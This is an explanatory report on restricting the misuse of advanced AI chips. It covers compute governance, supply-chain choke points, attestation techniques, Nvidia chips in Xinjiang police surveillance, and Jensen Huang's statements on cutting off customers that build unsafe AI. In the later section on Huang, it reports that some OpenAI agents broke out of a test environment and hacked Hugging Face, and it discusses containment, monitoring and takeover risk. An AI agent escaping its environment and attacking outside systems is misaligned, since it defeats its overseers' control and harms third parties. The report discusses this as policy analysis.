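# Restricting the misuse of advanced AI chips: the duties of sellers and users, and the proposals of AI researchers

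## What AI chips are and why their use is disputed

AI chips are processors that do the calculations for artificial intelligence models. Their makers sell them mainly to data centres, and the best known are made by the American company Nvidia, such as the H100 and B300. Training a leading AI model takes thousands of chips running for weeks or months, and only a handful of companies design them, manufacture them or own large numbers of them. Some researchers, legislators and campaigners therefore want those companies, or the states that govern them, to restrict what people do with the chips. A few want to build the restriction into the chip. Opponents reply that a chip is a general tool, and that its maker cannot tell from the chip whether a buyer will use it to study cancer or track dissidents.

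### From one chip to a training run

An AI model is essentially a very long list of numbers. To write a sentence or recognise a face, a computer combines those numbers with the input through billions of multiplications and additions. An ordinary processor does a few of these calculations at a time, while an AI chip does many thousands at once. Engineers call one arithmetic step on numbers with fractional parts an operation, or FLOP (short for "floating-point operation"). They call the computing power used to train or run models "compute".

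*Introducing the AI Chip Components Explorer* (2026), from the research institute Epoch AI, lists the components of an AI chip: the logic, which does the computing; high-bandwidth memory, which stores data and feeds it to the logic at high speed; and the packaging, which joins the two on a thin layer of silicon wiring. A B300 chip has 288 gigabytes of this memory, but a leading model still does not fit on one chip. Operators therefore mount chips in racks and cable them into a cluster that works as a single machine. Each chip computes its share and swaps results with the others before the next step. Distance slows the swapping, as the magazine Asterisk explained in 2023, so the chips of a cluster usually sit together in one data centre.

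Training produces the model. The chips run examples through it, measure how far its output is from the desired one, adjust the model's numbers to reduce the error, and repeat. Inference is running the finished model. A single request needs little computing, but a popular product answers so many that the total rivals training. OpenAI split its compute about evenly in 2025 between inference and making models, according to Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Users explorer* (2026). Making models includes experiments as well as final training runs, and Epoch AI estimates that experiments used most of OpenAI's research compute in 2024. A rule that covers only large training runs would therefore not apply to most of such a company's chip time.

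Laws and proposals often measure a training run by its total number of operations. A 2023 US executive order, since revoked, required developers to report to the government on training runs above 10^26 operations. An H100 chip manages roughly 4×10^14 operations a second in practice, well under its rated peak, because chips spend part of their time waiting for data. At that rate, 10,000 chips would take about 290 days to reach the threshold.

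- 10,000 chips × 4×10^14 = 4×10^18 operations a second
- 10^26 ÷ 4×10^18 = 2.5×10^7 seconds, or about 289 days
- with 100,000 chips, 2.5×10^6 seconds, or about 29 days

The second result slightly overstates the larger cluster's output, since coordination losses grow with size. Huxiu's *英伟达，“护城河”遭围攻* (2026), a Chinese business report, gives a price of about $30,000 for a high-end Nvidia chip. At that price, the smaller fleet costs $300 million and the larger one $3 billion, excluding servers and buildings. Both reach the same total number of operations, but the smaller fleet takes longer. A limit on operations would therefore cover both developers, whereas a limit on the number of chips in a cluster would cover only the one with the larger fleet.

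To add up chips of different makes, analysts convert them into H100s by comparing rated speeds. Epoch AI's *AI Chip Sales* counts one Google TPUv7 chip as about 2.3 H100s. Epoch AI's *Frontier labs don't use most AI compute (yet)* (2026) puts the world's total at the equivalent of around 20 million H100s by May 2026. If someone could use all of it at once at the rate in the example, it would pass 10^26 operations in about three and a half hours.

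### Why regulators look at compute

AI developers need compute, data and algorithms. Data and algorithms are information, which people can copy. *Computing Power and the Governance of Artificial Intelligence* (Sastry, Heim and colleagues, 2024) gave what has become the standard argument for regulating the hardware first. It named four properties of compute and suggested registries, reporting rules and limits on the chips themselves. Its nineteen authors came from OpenAI, universities and policy institutes.

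Large-scale AI computing is detectable because it takes thousands of chips in a big building with a large electricity supply. An H100 draws up to 700 watts, and Epoch AI estimates that a data centre draws about twice as much power as the chips inside it, so the 100,000 chips in the example would need about 140 megawatts. OpenAI's whole fleet had reached 1.9 gigawatts by the end of 2025, enough for about 1.5 million average American homes. A grid operator will notice a customer of that size, but can't tell from its electricity use whether it is training a model to design weapons or to translate text.

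Compute is also excludable, because chips are physical objects that a seller can withhold. However, the UN Scientific Advisory Board's *Verification of Frontier AI* points out that a developer can rent capacity in another country. Controlling the chips used to train a model also does not control copies of the model, because a trained model is a file, and nobody can recall a file once it has spread.

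The third property is that people can measure compute and check the measurement. A regulator who knows how many chips a company has, and for how many days it ran them, can calculate the most training it could have done. But the amount of compute is only a rough guide to danger, as Sastry and colleagues concede, because better algorithms get more out of the same compute and a narrow model with dangerous abilities may need little of it.

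Last, a few firms control the supply, so a government has few parties to deal with. The rule also need not affect many other products. In a summary of the paper, the Leverhulme Centre for the Future of Intelligence put data-centre AI chips at under 1% of high-end chips made in 2022, and about one in 400,000 of all chips.

The UN board adds a fifth premise, on which the other four depend: advanced AI requires huge amounts of compute. It reports that the compute used to train leading models had doubled roughly every six months for a decade. If that trend reversed and a dangerous model needed only a roomful of ordinary computers, it would hardly matter that AI chips could still be detected.

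### The narrow points of the supply chain

The supply chain for AI chips begins in the Netherlands with ASML. Lahiri (2026) notes in *ASML's Latest EUV Breakthrough Puts Would-Be Rivals Further Behind* that ASML is the only company that makes commercial machines for extreme ultraviolet lithography, which print the finest circuit patterns onto silicon. Sirois (2026) reports in *Chinese Competitors Aren't Eroding ASML's EUV Core Monopoly* that by October ASML's machines had sold out through 2028.

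The main buyer of those machines for AI purposes is TSMC of Taiwan, which manufactures chips to other companies' designs. In the second quarter of 2026, TSMC had 72.5% of the world market for this contract manufacturing, compared with 5.9% for Samsung of South Korea and 5.4% for SMIC of China, according to TrendForce's *Global Foundry Revenue Approaches US$53.49 Billion in 2Q26* (2026). That market includes chips for televisions and laptops. For the most advanced AI chips alone, the UN board puts TSMC's share at about 90%. Three firms supply high-bandwidth memory. In the same quarter, SK Hynix had 50% of that market, Samsung 33% and Micron 18%, according to Counterpoint Research's *Global DRAM and HBM Market Share* (2026). TSMC then packages the memory and logic chips together.

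Of these choke points, restricting high-bandwidth memory or advanced packaging would affect almost entirely AI. Epoch AI estimates that four American designers (Nvidia, Google, AMD and Amazon) bought nearly all the high-bandwidth memory in the second half of 2025, and about 80–85% of TSMC's advanced packaging once it had expanded. They bought only about 11% of the most advanced logic wafers, the silicon discs from which manufacturers cut the computing part of a chip, because phones and personal computers use those too.

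Nvidia's share depends on the measure. It supplies about three-fifths of AI computing power, according to Hindustan Times' *Nvidia’s rivals, from AMD to Google* (2026), but holds around 90% of the market for AI processors, according to Huxiu's report. The figures probably differ because Google has built chips mostly for its own use, and these add to the world's computing power without being sold. Google and Amazon have now begun to sell their chips to others. The Information's *AMD and Google Chip Away at Nvidia as Huang Exit Shakes Customers* reports that some customers were turning to rivals' chips even before Jensen Huang resigned as Nvidia's chief executive in November 2026.

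Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Owners Explorer* (2026) estimates that Amazon, Google, Meta, Microsoft and Oracle hold over 70% of the world's AI compute, with Google alone holding about a quarter. Chinese companies own just over 5%, not counting smuggled chips and whatever they rent abroad. The people who use chips often rent them from cloud companies instead of buying them from the seller. OpenAI and Anthropic, two of the largest users, rent this way and own very little compute themselves.

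### What a restriction can target, and who can impose it

According to the article in Asterisk, a regulator has to find out who holds the chips, what they are used for, and whether the country where they are located enforces the rules. A restriction can address any one of these by limiting access, use or location. A company or a state can impose it, or the hardware can enforce it.

| | Company | State | Hardware |
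|---|---|---|---|
| **Access** (who gets the chip) | Refuses an order or closes a rental account | Requires a licence for the sale | Stops working without a valid permission |
| **Location** (where the chip is) | Asks which data centre will house it | Forbids shipment to listed countries | Answers a timed signal, which limits how far away it can be |
| **Use** (what the chip computes) | Forbids certain purposes in the contract | Outlaws a practice or caps the size of training runs | Checks or records the programs it runs |

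Success in one row does not guarantee success in the next. An approved buyer in a permitted country can put a chip to a forbidden use, and a smuggled chip may only ever be used to forecast the weather. Renting separates access from location, since the customer can be on another continent from the machine. Most existing law, including the American export rules, works on the first two rows because customs officers can inspect shipments and banks can trace payments. Critics usually care about use, which is the hardest to observe.

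People write the rules that a chip enforces, and whoever can change those rules controls how the chip can be used. Building enforcement into the chip doesn't settle whether that should be the manufacturer, a government or several governments together.

### How a chip can prove something about itself

Proposals for the hardware column rely on a few techniques from computer security, most of them already common in phones and bank cards.

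A digital signature shows who approved a message. The signer holds a secret key and publishes a matching public key. Software uses the secret key and the message to compute a short code. Anyone with the public key can check that the code fits the message, and the check fails if even one character of the message has changed. The signature does not hide the message or prove that it is true, and anyone who steals the secret key can forge the owner's signature.

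Firmware is the low-level software that controls how a device's hardware starts up and works. Manufacturers can update it after a sale, so it is the easiest place to add a restriction to chips that already exist. To stop owners from installing a version without the restriction, the chip can check at start-up that its firmware has the manufacturer's digital signature and refuse to load anything else. A bug in that check may let owners load unrestricted firmware.

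In attestation, the device itself signs. The manufacturer places a secret key inside each chip. An inspector, who may be far away, sends a fresh random number, and the chip returns it with a signed statement of its identity, its firmware or what it has run. The random number prevents the owner from replaying an old answer. An attestation is only as good as the measurements behind it. The UN board gives the example of power meters and network monitors fitted to existing machines, which could attest to how much energy the chips used and how much they communicated, but not to what they computed.

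All this works only if nobody has taken the chip apart, and the person with the strongest motive to do so has it in their own building. Tamper-evident seals, casings and sensors leave a visible or recorded trace when someone opens a device. Some designs also erase the secret keys, so the chip can no longer attest to anything. A trace helps only if someone inspects the device or the device can report it. It is unclear how well such protection would withstand a government's laboratory. The UN board found that expert estimates for hardware verification between states ranged from two years and tens of millions of dollars to "total impossibility".

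### The dispute

Few industries give suppliers as much leverage over how their products are used as the AI chip industry does. A company that Nvidia, TSMC or a large cloud provider turns away cannot easily find an equivalent supplier, especially while memory and lithography machines are sold out years ahead. During such shortages, refusing a customer also costs a supplier little, because another is waiting to buy the same chips. People who want suppliers to act argue on this basis that a firm that can hinder serious harm at little cost has a duty to do so.

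The opposing case starts from the fact that AI chips are a general-purpose technology. The same model of chip can serve a hospital, a chatbot or a secret police force, and inspecting the chip will not reveal which. The seller knows the buyer's name and address, but knows less about who has the chip after each resale. A cloud company can see more, such as who pays, how many chips they use and for how long, but usually not what the chips are used to do. Giving suppliers more information would also cause harm. Sastry and colleagues list threats to personal privacy, leaks of commercial secrets and a concentration of power among the risks of governing compute.

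Refusing to sell chips can also weaken the leverage that comes from supplying them. Chinese manufacturers supplied about 41% of the AI processors sold in China in 2025, against Nvidia's 55%, according to The Decoder's *Chinese chipmakers now control 41 percent of China's AI accelerator market*. When an American firm refuses a customer that can buy domestic chips instead, the customer loses some quality and time, and the domestic chipmaker gains a buyer. This objection applies more strongly to cutting off a large state than to cutting off a small company, which has no chip industry of its own.

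Much of the disagreement is about timing. A seller has the most control before delivery, when it has only the buyer's word about how the chips will be used. Evidence of abuse tends to emerge years later, from journalists or leaked documents, when the chips no longer belong to the seller. A company that rents out its chips can still end the lease at that point.

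## Nvidia processors in Xinjiang's police surveillance

A surveillance centre in Urumqi, the capital of China's Xinjiang region, had used American processors for about four years before the case became widely known. Roughly 12 million Uyghurs, a mostly Muslim minority, live in Xinjiang. The US government says that China has put Uyghurs and other minorities there into internment camps and forced labour, and it calls the treatment of the Uyghurs genocide. The Chinese government denies any abuses. Nvidia sold the chips to a Chinese computer maker rather than to the police, and it did not run the surveillance. The dispute is over what Nvidia owed to the people being watched.

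### The computing centre in Urumqi

Paul Mozur and Don Clark reported in the New York Times in November 2020 that Intel and Nvidia chips had powered the Urumqi Cloud Computing Center since it opened in 2016 (reposted in Low, 2020). Its machines could process more surveillance footage in a day than a person could watch in a year. They searched for faces and patterns of behaviour, tracked cars and monitored phones.

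AI chips are well suited to face recognition on that scale. Software finds the faces in each frame of video, and a trained model turns each face into a list of a few hundred numbers. The computer compares that list with the lists for people the police want to find and sends an alert if two match closely enough. One camera's video needs little computation, but a city has thousands of cameras running around the clock.

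*Xinjiang* (2020), a release from the Congressional-Executive Commission on China, a US government body that monitors human rights in China, describes the centre's work as "predictive policing". Besides looking for known suspects, officers search video and other data for behaviour that the Chinese Communist Party considers dangerous or disloyal. Campaign for Uyghurs (2026), an advocacy group, describes a related system, the Integrated Joint Operations Platform, which automatically rates people's "risk". A rating can lead to interrogation, detention or "re-education".

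The evidence that the Urumqi centre worked for the police is strong, though partly circumstantial. Two data centres run by Chinese security forces were next door, according to the copy of the article in Technology Times, and six prisons and re-education centres were nearby. When a Times reporter tried to visit in 2019, plainclothes police followed him and a guard turned him away. It probably matters more that Sugon, the Chinese supercomputer company that built the centre, had described it as a surveillance centre. Official Chinese media had described it the same way. Outsiders still cannot tell how much computing time each user received, since a large centre can serve many users at once.

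Nvidia could have learned of the computer from the Top500, a public ranking of the world's fastest computers that gives each machine's location, builder and processors. The computer entered the ranking at number 221 in 2018, and new chips helped lift it to number 135 in November 2019. By then newspapers had reported on the camps, and the US Commerce Department had put Sugon on its Entity List, a register of organisations to which American firms may sell most technology only with a licence. The department did so in June 2019 because of the military uses of Sugon's supercomputers, not because of Xinjiang. Sugon may have bought the new chips before then, so the higher ranking doesn't prove an illegal sale.

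In October 2019 the department also began listing organisations for their part in repression in Xinjiang, and by December 2020 it had listed 48. That month the commission's chairs, Representative James McGovern and Senator Marco Rubio, wrote to the chief executives of Intel and Nvidia. They asked Nvidia how much it earned from listed organisations, what checks it had made before selling to them, and to what extent it had known that its products would support China's police and security ministries. The Asia Pacific Foundation of Canada, a research organisation, noted that Intel and Nvidia had originally sold the chips to Sugon, and that it was unclear whether the companies had known what the chips would be used for.

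### Later findings and the companies' replies

*China Uyghur Analytic Projects Require Intel And NVIDIA, Intel Condemns, NVIDIA Silent*, a report by the video surveillance trade publication IPVM, identifies at least eight Chinese police projects whose procurement documents required Nvidia and Intel chips to run software for detecting Uyghurs. Because the buyers specified both the ethnic purpose and the brand of chip, this use is harder to explain as an accident of resale. Intel told IPVM that it had not known about the use, condemned it, and said it did not always control where its chips ended up. Nvidia did not respond to repeated requests for comment.

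In September 2025 the Associated Press published a much wider investigation of American technology companies, *Silicon Valley enabled brutal mass detention and surveillance in China* (2025). According to The Independent, it began with leaked emails and a database from Landasoft, a Chinese surveillance firm whose software was central to the detention campaign. The reporters also had more than 4,000 Chinese procurement bids from the digital magazine ChinaFile, many of which showed police buying foreign technology.

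This time Nvidia responded. In the version of the investigation published by Fortune (2025), the company said that it does not make surveillance systems or software, does not work with Chinese police, and did not design the H20 for police surveillance. The H20 is a chip that Nvidia weakened to comply with US limits on sales to China. But in 2022 Nvidia had posted on WeChat, a Chinese social network, that two Chinese surveillance firms, Watrix and GEOAI, used its chips to train patrol drones and systems that identify people by their walk. Nvidia told the Associated Press that those relationships had ended. Nvidia's denials that it makes surveillance systems or works with Chinese police do not contradict the claim that police use its chips.

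More chips may since have gone to the region. A 2025 Bloomberg investigation, which The Decoder summarised, found plans for 39 data centres in Xinjiang and the neighbouring province of Qinghai. The operators planned to use more than 115,000 Nvidia H100 or H200 chips, which the United States had restricted since 2022. The project documents did not explain how they would get them. About 70% of the capacity was to go into one government-backed complex near the desert city of Yiwu. RCR Wireless' *China aims to deploy 115,000 Nvidia AI GPUs* reports that the Xinjiang government also announced a separate plan in April 2024 for a large computing centre in Urumqi.

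Not all of these can be counted as police computers. One of the projects planned to lease its servers to Infinigence AI, a company that wants to sell computing power like electricity or water, and cheap power and land are a commercial reason to build in western China. However, C4ADS, an American research group that investigates security threats and illicit networks, argues in *Hardwired Repression* (2026) that data centres are the foundation of Chinese mass surveillance, because they store and process the biometric data and communications records that the police use. If C4ADS is right, a general data centre in Xinjiang deserves closer scrutiny than one elsewhere, even when its plans don't mention the police.

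### The UN Guiding Principles

Human rights advocates judge such sales by the UN Guiding Principles on Business and Human Rights. John Ruggie, a Harvard political scientist, drafted the principles for the UN, and the Human Rights Council endorsed them in 2011. Many large companies have adopted them as policy, though they are not a treaty and no court enforces them. A company's responsibility under the principles goes beyond obeying national law, so a sale that is legal in both countries can still fall short of them.

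The principles ask every company to carry out continuing human rights due diligence. The company looks for harm that its business does or could do to people, acts on what it finds, tracks whether the action worked, and reports on it publicly. The process covers customers as well as suppliers. A company's connection to a harm determines what it must do about that harm.

| Connection | Example with chips | What the company should do |
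|---|---|---|
| It causes the harm | It runs an ethnic face search for the police itself | Stop, and provide a remedy to the victims |
| It contributes to the harm | It tunes its chips for a police contractor's face search | Stop its own part, press the others to stop, and help provide a remedy |
| Its product is directly linked to the harm | Police buy its standard chips through a reseller | Use its influence to prevent or reduce the harm; it need not provide a remedy itself |

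The UN human rights office's 2012 guide to the principles gives an example of a direct link that resembles the chip case. Clinics use medical scanners to identify female foetuses, which parents then abort because they want boys. The scanner is a general-purpose product with a mostly good record, and its maker takes no part in the decision, but the maker is still linked to the harm and should do what it can. As an example of contribution, the guide describes an internet company that gives user data to a government, which uses it to find and prosecute dissidents.

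In 2017 Ruggie wrote that whether a company contributed to a harm or is only directly linked to it depends on how far the company enabled or encouraged the harm, whether it knew or should have known about it, and how good its efforts to reduce it were. A company that is directly linked to a harm and does nothing for years after learning of it may eventually become a contributor.

### A chip sold through a distributor

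Suppose Nvidia sells standard chips to a distributor. The distributor sells them to a server maker, which supplies a police bureau that uses them to pick out Uyghur faces in street video. The bureau causes the harm. Nvidia is directly linked to that harm because its chips do the computing and a series of sales connects it with the bureau, even if nobody at Nvidia has heard of the bureau.

Whether Nvidia also contributed depends on its own conduct. If it made reasonable checks and saw no warning signs, it probably did not. That conclusion would change if its engineers helped the server company speed up the face search, if its sales staff promoted the chips for police work, or if it kept supplying the same distributor after credible reports of the abuse.

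Nvidia must then consider what influence it has. It has no contract with the police, but the distributor needs its chips. Nvidia can make the distributor disclose who buys them and where they will run, forbid resale to certain police projects, inspect the sales records and refuse the next order. It can do less about the thousand chips already in the servers, perhaps withholding software updates and repairs. If these measures fail, it should consider ending the relationship. Under the principles, it should weigh how important the relationship is and whether leaving would itself harm people, and it should act faster when the abuse is severe. Mass detention on ethnic grounds is among the most severe abuses.

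The actual supply chain in Urumqi was shorter, because Nvidia's customer was the company that built the centre. On the public evidence, a direct link between Nvidia and the surveillance is hard to deny. Whether Nvidia contributed to the surveillance is less certain, and depends on what it supplied after Sugon's description of the centre became public and on whether Nvidia's engineers helped with the installation. McGovern and Rubio's questions about checks and knowledge covered roughly these facts.

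### What Nvidia has committed itself to

Nvidia's code of conduct, *Our Code*, requires more of employees than obeying the law. Before going ahead with an action, an employee must be able to say that it is legal, that it is consistent with the code and Nvidia's values, and that they could defend it if it became public. A sale to a builder of police surveillance centres could be legal but still fail this test because the employee could not defend it publicly.

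The code requires less of other companies. Nvidia expects all third parties it does business with to act consistently with the code, and gives as examples consultants, contractors and other service providers, all of whom it pays. Taken literally, "all third parties" would also include distributors and customers. The rule on international trade requires products to comply with the import and export regulations of the United States and of the countries where they are available.

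NVIDIA's (2026) fiscal 2026 sustainability report covers human rights under responsible business, beside a section on trustworthy AI, and covers responsible sourcing in the chapter on how Nvidia makes its products. In his opening message, Huang writes that "we have a responsibility" to deploy AI responsibly. He describes the industry as a five-layer cake, with chips near the bottom and applications at the top, and gives cancer screening, flood maps and factory simulations as examples of applications. Police surveillance is also an application, and his general promise of responsible deployment gives little indication of what Nvidia would do if a customer used its chips for that.

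Nvidia's commitments about production are more specific. *Jensen Huang's Tech Helped Capture Uyghurs* (Kashgar Times, 2026) reports that the company's published statements on forced labour align its supply chain with the Uyghur Forced Labor Prevention Act and provide for outside audits of important suppliers. Kashgar Times is an advocacy newsletter and a harsh critic of Nvidia, but the difference it describes has a plausible legal cause. The act bars goods from Xinjiang from the American market unless the importer can show that they were made without forced labour, so a company that ignores its suppliers can lose shipments at the border. American law has no similar presumption against exporting chips to Xinjiang, and relies mainly on lists of named buyers and limits on chip performance.

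### Huang's answer on legality

On 1 December 2026 the leaders of two House committees questioned Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, under oath. They released the transcript three days later. Reuters' *Jensen Huang left many questions unanswered when lawmakers queried Nvidia CEO* (2026) reports that Huang said he would sell chips to the Chinese technology company Alibaba even if he knew they were potentially being used for facial recognition of Uyghurs. "If it's legal for us to do so, we would do so," he said.

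The Select Committee on the CCP's *Chairmen Moolenaar and Mast Release Complete Transcript of Jensen Huang Transcribed Interview* (2026) draws the stronger conclusion that Huang would sell to a company involved in a genocide and has no concern for human rights. As Reuters describes it, the question was a hypothetical one about a potential use, and Huang's answer is not an admission that Nvidia has supplied such a project. But he could have said that he would investigate or ask Alibaba for assurances, and in the exchange Reuters quotes, he gave legality as his only condition.

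Two days later, in *Statement of Jensen Huang*, Huang (2026) repeated this position to the Senate Banking Committee, writing that "the U.S. government sets policy, and NVIDIA's responsibility is to comply fully". There is a respectable argument for this. Governments have intelligence services and diplomats, and they answer to voters. A chief executive who decides which foreign institutions deserve computers is exercising a power nobody gave him and may well use it inconsistently.

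Legal restrictions can come late. The Urumqi centre opened in 2016, but the US did not add Sugon to the Entity List until 2019, and the first listings over Xinjiang followed that October. For the first three years, a seller who asked only whether the sale was legal would have had little reason to stop. By then, many of the chips would already have been in place. The Guiding Principles are largely meant to cover such gaps, and Nvidia's own code includes two more questions after the one about legality.

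### Whether a maker can police resale

Chip companies can also reply that they would act if they could, but they lose track of general-purpose chips once they are sold. Intel gave IPVM a similar answer. Huang told the Senate that no company alone can stop smuggling, although Nvidia has added compliance staff and software to detect it. He has a point. If operators in Xinjiang can plan for 115,000 restricted chips despite a federal ban, a clause in a distributor's contract won't stop every sale. A chip can pass through several traders in different countries, and none of them has to tell Nvidia the truth.

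In the Urumqi case, however, Nvidia sold directly to Sugon, which had publicly described the centre's purpose, and the computer was in a public ranking. A trade publication was able to find the procurement documents for the eight police projects, which listed the chips required. ChinaFile collected thousands of such bids, and Nvidia had the resources to search them for its own name. According to IPVM, Nvidia had also heavily promoted its chips for Chinese "smart cities", so it would have had some idea of what that sector buys.

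Chipmakers can know a good deal about their larger customers. In January 2026 John Moolenaar, chairman of the Select Committee on the CCP, wrote to the Commerce Secretary about documents on Nvidia's dealings with DeepSeek, a Chinese AI developer. Moolenaar, a persistent critic of Nvidia, said the documents showed that the company gave technical support for a model that China's military later used. Nvidia described the relationship as a way to promote AI development and improve its products. Engineers who help a customer run a model know more about that customer than a wholesaler of spare parts would, though they may not know who will use the model.

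The Guiding Principles do not require a maker to follow every chip. A company with too many business partners to examine them all should start where the risk to people is greatest. For Nvidia that might mean checking buyers of large clusters, suppliers to the police and any data centre in Xinjiang, but not a university's order for eight chips. Such checks would have had a good chance of catching Sugon, though they would miss smuggled chips, and a determined police force could still buy through a front company.

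A refusal by Nvidia to sell to the police would probably have had more effect in 2018 than it would today. Millward and Peterson (2020) wrote for the Brookings Institution that Western companies were selling Chinese firms core hardware, including chips, for which China had no viable substitutes. IPVM found police projects that required American chips while the Chinese government was promoting domestic ones. A police bureau that Nvidia turned away in 2018 would have had to accept much slower machines or buy smuggled chips. Chinese chipmakers have since won a large share of their home market, so a bureau turned away today could probably buy from one of them.

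## Nvidia and the question of cutting off customers

On 14 October 2026 Jensen Huang said that he would stop supplying chips to a customer that was building unsafe AI. Seven weeks later, when House members asked him about selling to Alibaba, he said his only condition was that the sale be legal. His October answer set a stricter standard, because American law does not forbid selling chips to a developer with poor safety practices. To cut off such a developer, Nvidia would have to refuse a lawful sale on its own judgement.

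### What Huang said

Emily Chang of Bloomberg asked Huang in London whether he would cut off a customer who built unsafe AI. "It's a hypothetical, but yes," he replied, according to The Straits Times' *Nvidia CEO says he would cut off buyers who build unsafe AI* (2026). He said he would talk to the customer first. He also said that Nvidia does not run other people's companies and that there is a limit to how far it judges their use of a general-purpose technology.

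Huang does not seem to expect the case to arise. He thinks that developers can control AI and deploy it safely, and that the current level of concern is unwarranted. He wants to speed up the development of monitoring and of containment, which keeps an AI system inside the environment where its developers intend it to run. Since AI would do the monitoring, he concludes that "we should accelerate AI technology".

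Huang had been blunter in September, on Ezra Klein's New York Times podcast. *'Don't ship the product'* (Dina, 2026) summarises the conversation, much of which concerned AI agents, programs that carry out long tasks on their own. Some of OpenAI's agents had broken out of a test environment and hacked Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. If labs say they cannot contain their experiments, Huang said, "we have to shut the labs down". He also said that a company that released an unsafe product could be sued and perhaps prosecuted.

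That standard sounds stricter than the October one, but it depends on a lab admitting that it cannot contain its experiments, which labs have strong reasons not to do. Huang described the Hugging Face attack as two engineering problems, poor isolation of the agents and a failure to tell them which methods were off limits. On that view, a lab can have a serious escape and remain a customer as long as it can plausibly promise a fix. He also did not say that Nvidia would carry out the shutdown.

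Huang has been less consistent about what the state should do. At a software conference in September, he saw no need for new laws and urged companies to go at full speed unless a product turned out to be dangerous. But he told Klein that he supported outside safety auditors. Roach (2026) reports in *Nvidia CEO says 'we have to shut the labs down'* that Huang does not oppose regulation, though he called the labs' current fears a "distraction".

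### The exchange with Geoffrey Hinton

Geoffrey Hinton, a Nobel laureate whose research helped found modern AI, estimates a 10% to 20% risk that AI will kill off humanity within a few decades. Huang told Klein that such figures have no scientific basis and that voicing them was "irresponsible". He recalled Hinton's advice to stop training radiologists, who are still in demand, and said that all of Hinton's predictions had been wrong.

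Hinton answered in the Guardian on 13 October. Constantin (2026) recounts in *‘We’re creating alien beings’* that Hinton said he was pointing to a serious risk, not predicting anything specific. He argued that nobody would board a bus with a 10% chance of crashing, and that if AI takes over "you don't get a second chance". The same day, he and about 400 other scientists signed an open letter asking for an international body to oversee containment.

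Huang is right that the 10% figure can't be derived from data, since nothing like an AI takeover has happened before. Hinton's mistake about radiologists is also a fair reason to distrust his forecasts. But the bus argument holds even if the number is far too high, because most people would also refuse a bus with a 1% chance of crashing. Huang's confidence that developers can control AI is also a prediction, and it is no better supported by data.

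Hinton's reply concerned the size of the danger, not Nvidia's sales, but the disagreement bears on when a supplier should act. Someone who accepts the bus argument would want a developer to show that its controls work before receiving the chips. Huang's position implies that Nvidia should keep shipping until there is good reason to think the controls have failed.

### What a refusal would need

Nvidia would need to define "unsafe" before it could cut off a developer for building unsafe AI. The word might cover a lab whose agents have escaped, a lab that releases models without outside testing, or any lab whose models could help someone make a weapon. A strict rule about escapes would have applied to OpenAI in 2026. It would also give labs a reason to hide escapes, since Nvidia could cut them off for disclosing one.

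Nvidia would then need evidence about the customer. It knows what a company has ordered, and its engineers may know how well a model runs, but Nvidia can learn little from either about whether the model evades its monitors. An outside auditor could find out more. Nvidia could in principle make an audit a condition of supply, though Huang does not appear to have proposed this.

OpenAI and Anthropic rent most of their chips from cloud providers, so to cut off either company, Nvidia would have to persuade or oblige that company's providers to end the rental. If Nvidia instead stopped selling to one of those providers, it would also hurt thousands of unrelated customers.

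A developer that could be cut off would want to know who makes that decision and whether it could appeal. Nvidia's chief executive could act within a day but may be influenced by friendships, rivalries and the share price. An outside panel would be slower but easier to trust.

The law gives Nvidia considerable freedom to refuse customers. In *United States v. Colgate* (1919), the US Supreme Court held that a seller acting alone may generally choose its customers, provided that it is not trying to create or maintain a monopoly. That condition matters for Nvidia because it is the dominant seller of AI processors, and it matters especially if the customer designs competing chips, as Google and Amazon do. European competition law is stricter with dominant firms, which may have to show an objective justification for refusing an existing customer. Nvidia would run a much greater legal risk if it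 agreed with AMD to refuse a developer, because competition authorities treat a joint boycott more harshly than one firm's own decision. But if Nvidia acts alone, the developer can try to buy chips from AMD or rent them from Google.

Contracts are a separate obstacle. If Nvidia has already accepted an order, it may owe damages for not delivering unless the contract lets it withdraw. A safety clause agreed before the sale would solve much of this problem and would require Nvidia to define "unsafe".

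Nvidia does not appear to have published a definition of such cases, the standard of evidence it would apply, who would decide them, or a contract term covering them. Its *Security and Compliance* page lists certificates for customs programmes and cloud security, which concern Nvidia's own conduct. Without published terms, developers cannot tell what would lead Nvidia to stop supplying them, so Huang's statement gives them little reason to behave differently.

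Even a firm refusal by Nvidia to sell to a developer would work slowly, because the developer would keep the chips it already had and mainly lose access to the next generation. Nvidia has ruled out disabling chips remotely. It argued that a built-in kill switch would give hackers a way in (Export Compliance Daily, 2025).

### Whether Nvidia should be the one to decide

Nvidia earns money from nearly every safety measure Huang recommends. He expects the computing power used to evaluate models could grow tenfold, and Nvidia would supply much of it. Dina's *Nvidia's Jensen Huang says he would cut off customers* (2026) points out that the company is also building a team to vet agents before deployment, on the theory that lack of trust holds back their adoption. Wider adoption would increase demand for chips. Even Nvidia's US$250 million gift to British AI safety research, spread over five years,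 consists of computing time, not cash.

Huang may still be right. Monitoring an AI system takes computing power regardless of who sells it, and a catastrophe caused by a customer would be terrible for Nvidia. But refusing a customer is the only measure on his list that would lose Nvidia a sale, and he hedged it the most. Cutting off a leading lab would hurt Nvidia even during a chip shortage, because the lab's growth helps sustain demand for chips. Nvidia also bought a stake in OpenAI in 2024.

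Nvidia might also refuse customers too readily. If Nvidia decided who may build AI, it would answer to its shareholders and would not have to explain its decisions to developers or the public. It could judge a rival chip designer "unsafe" more easily than a loyal customer. Huang's remark about not running other people's companies may be self-serving, but he is also declining a power that many people would not want him to have.

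The state, rather than the seller, can decide which customers may buy chips, and for some sales it already does. When the US government allowed Nvidia to sell its H200 chip to China in January 2026, it limited the sales to customers it had approved. This gives the decision a public basis, but the seller can still influence it. Newsday said the approval of the sales reflected Huang's growing power and his closeness to President Trump.

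Some American politicians also reject the idea that the technology's many uses excuse the seller. Two senators wrote to Nvidia in 2025 that it had a responsibility to consider the national security implications of "the use and misuse of its products", according to Nextgov's *NVIDIA to keep Shanghai operations despite lawmaker concerns* (2025). Senator Elizabeth Warren went further, arguing that military use means the chips sold to China are not general-purpose, as Quartz (2026) reported. That argument is weak, because armies also use general-purpose products such as lorries and spreadsheets. The senators' letter is harder to answer, because a seller can often learn a buyer's purpose from the buyer, even though it may be unable to tell from the chip.

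### How a chip seller checks a customer

Nvidia already refuses many buyers, though for another reason. In 2025 it drew up a list of approved buyers in Singapore, Malaysia and Japan to stop diversion, the movement of chips from a declared buyer or place to a forbidden one. Dina reports that more than half of Nvidia's previous customers in the region failed to qualify.

Such vetting is a know-your-customer check, which banks have long done on people who open accounts. The seller establishes who the company is, who owns it and where its money comes from, and compares the names with government lists. It also asks where the chips will run and who will use them, and looks for inconsistent answers. A firm founded last year that has one director and places a billion-dollar order deserves more questions than an established telephone company.

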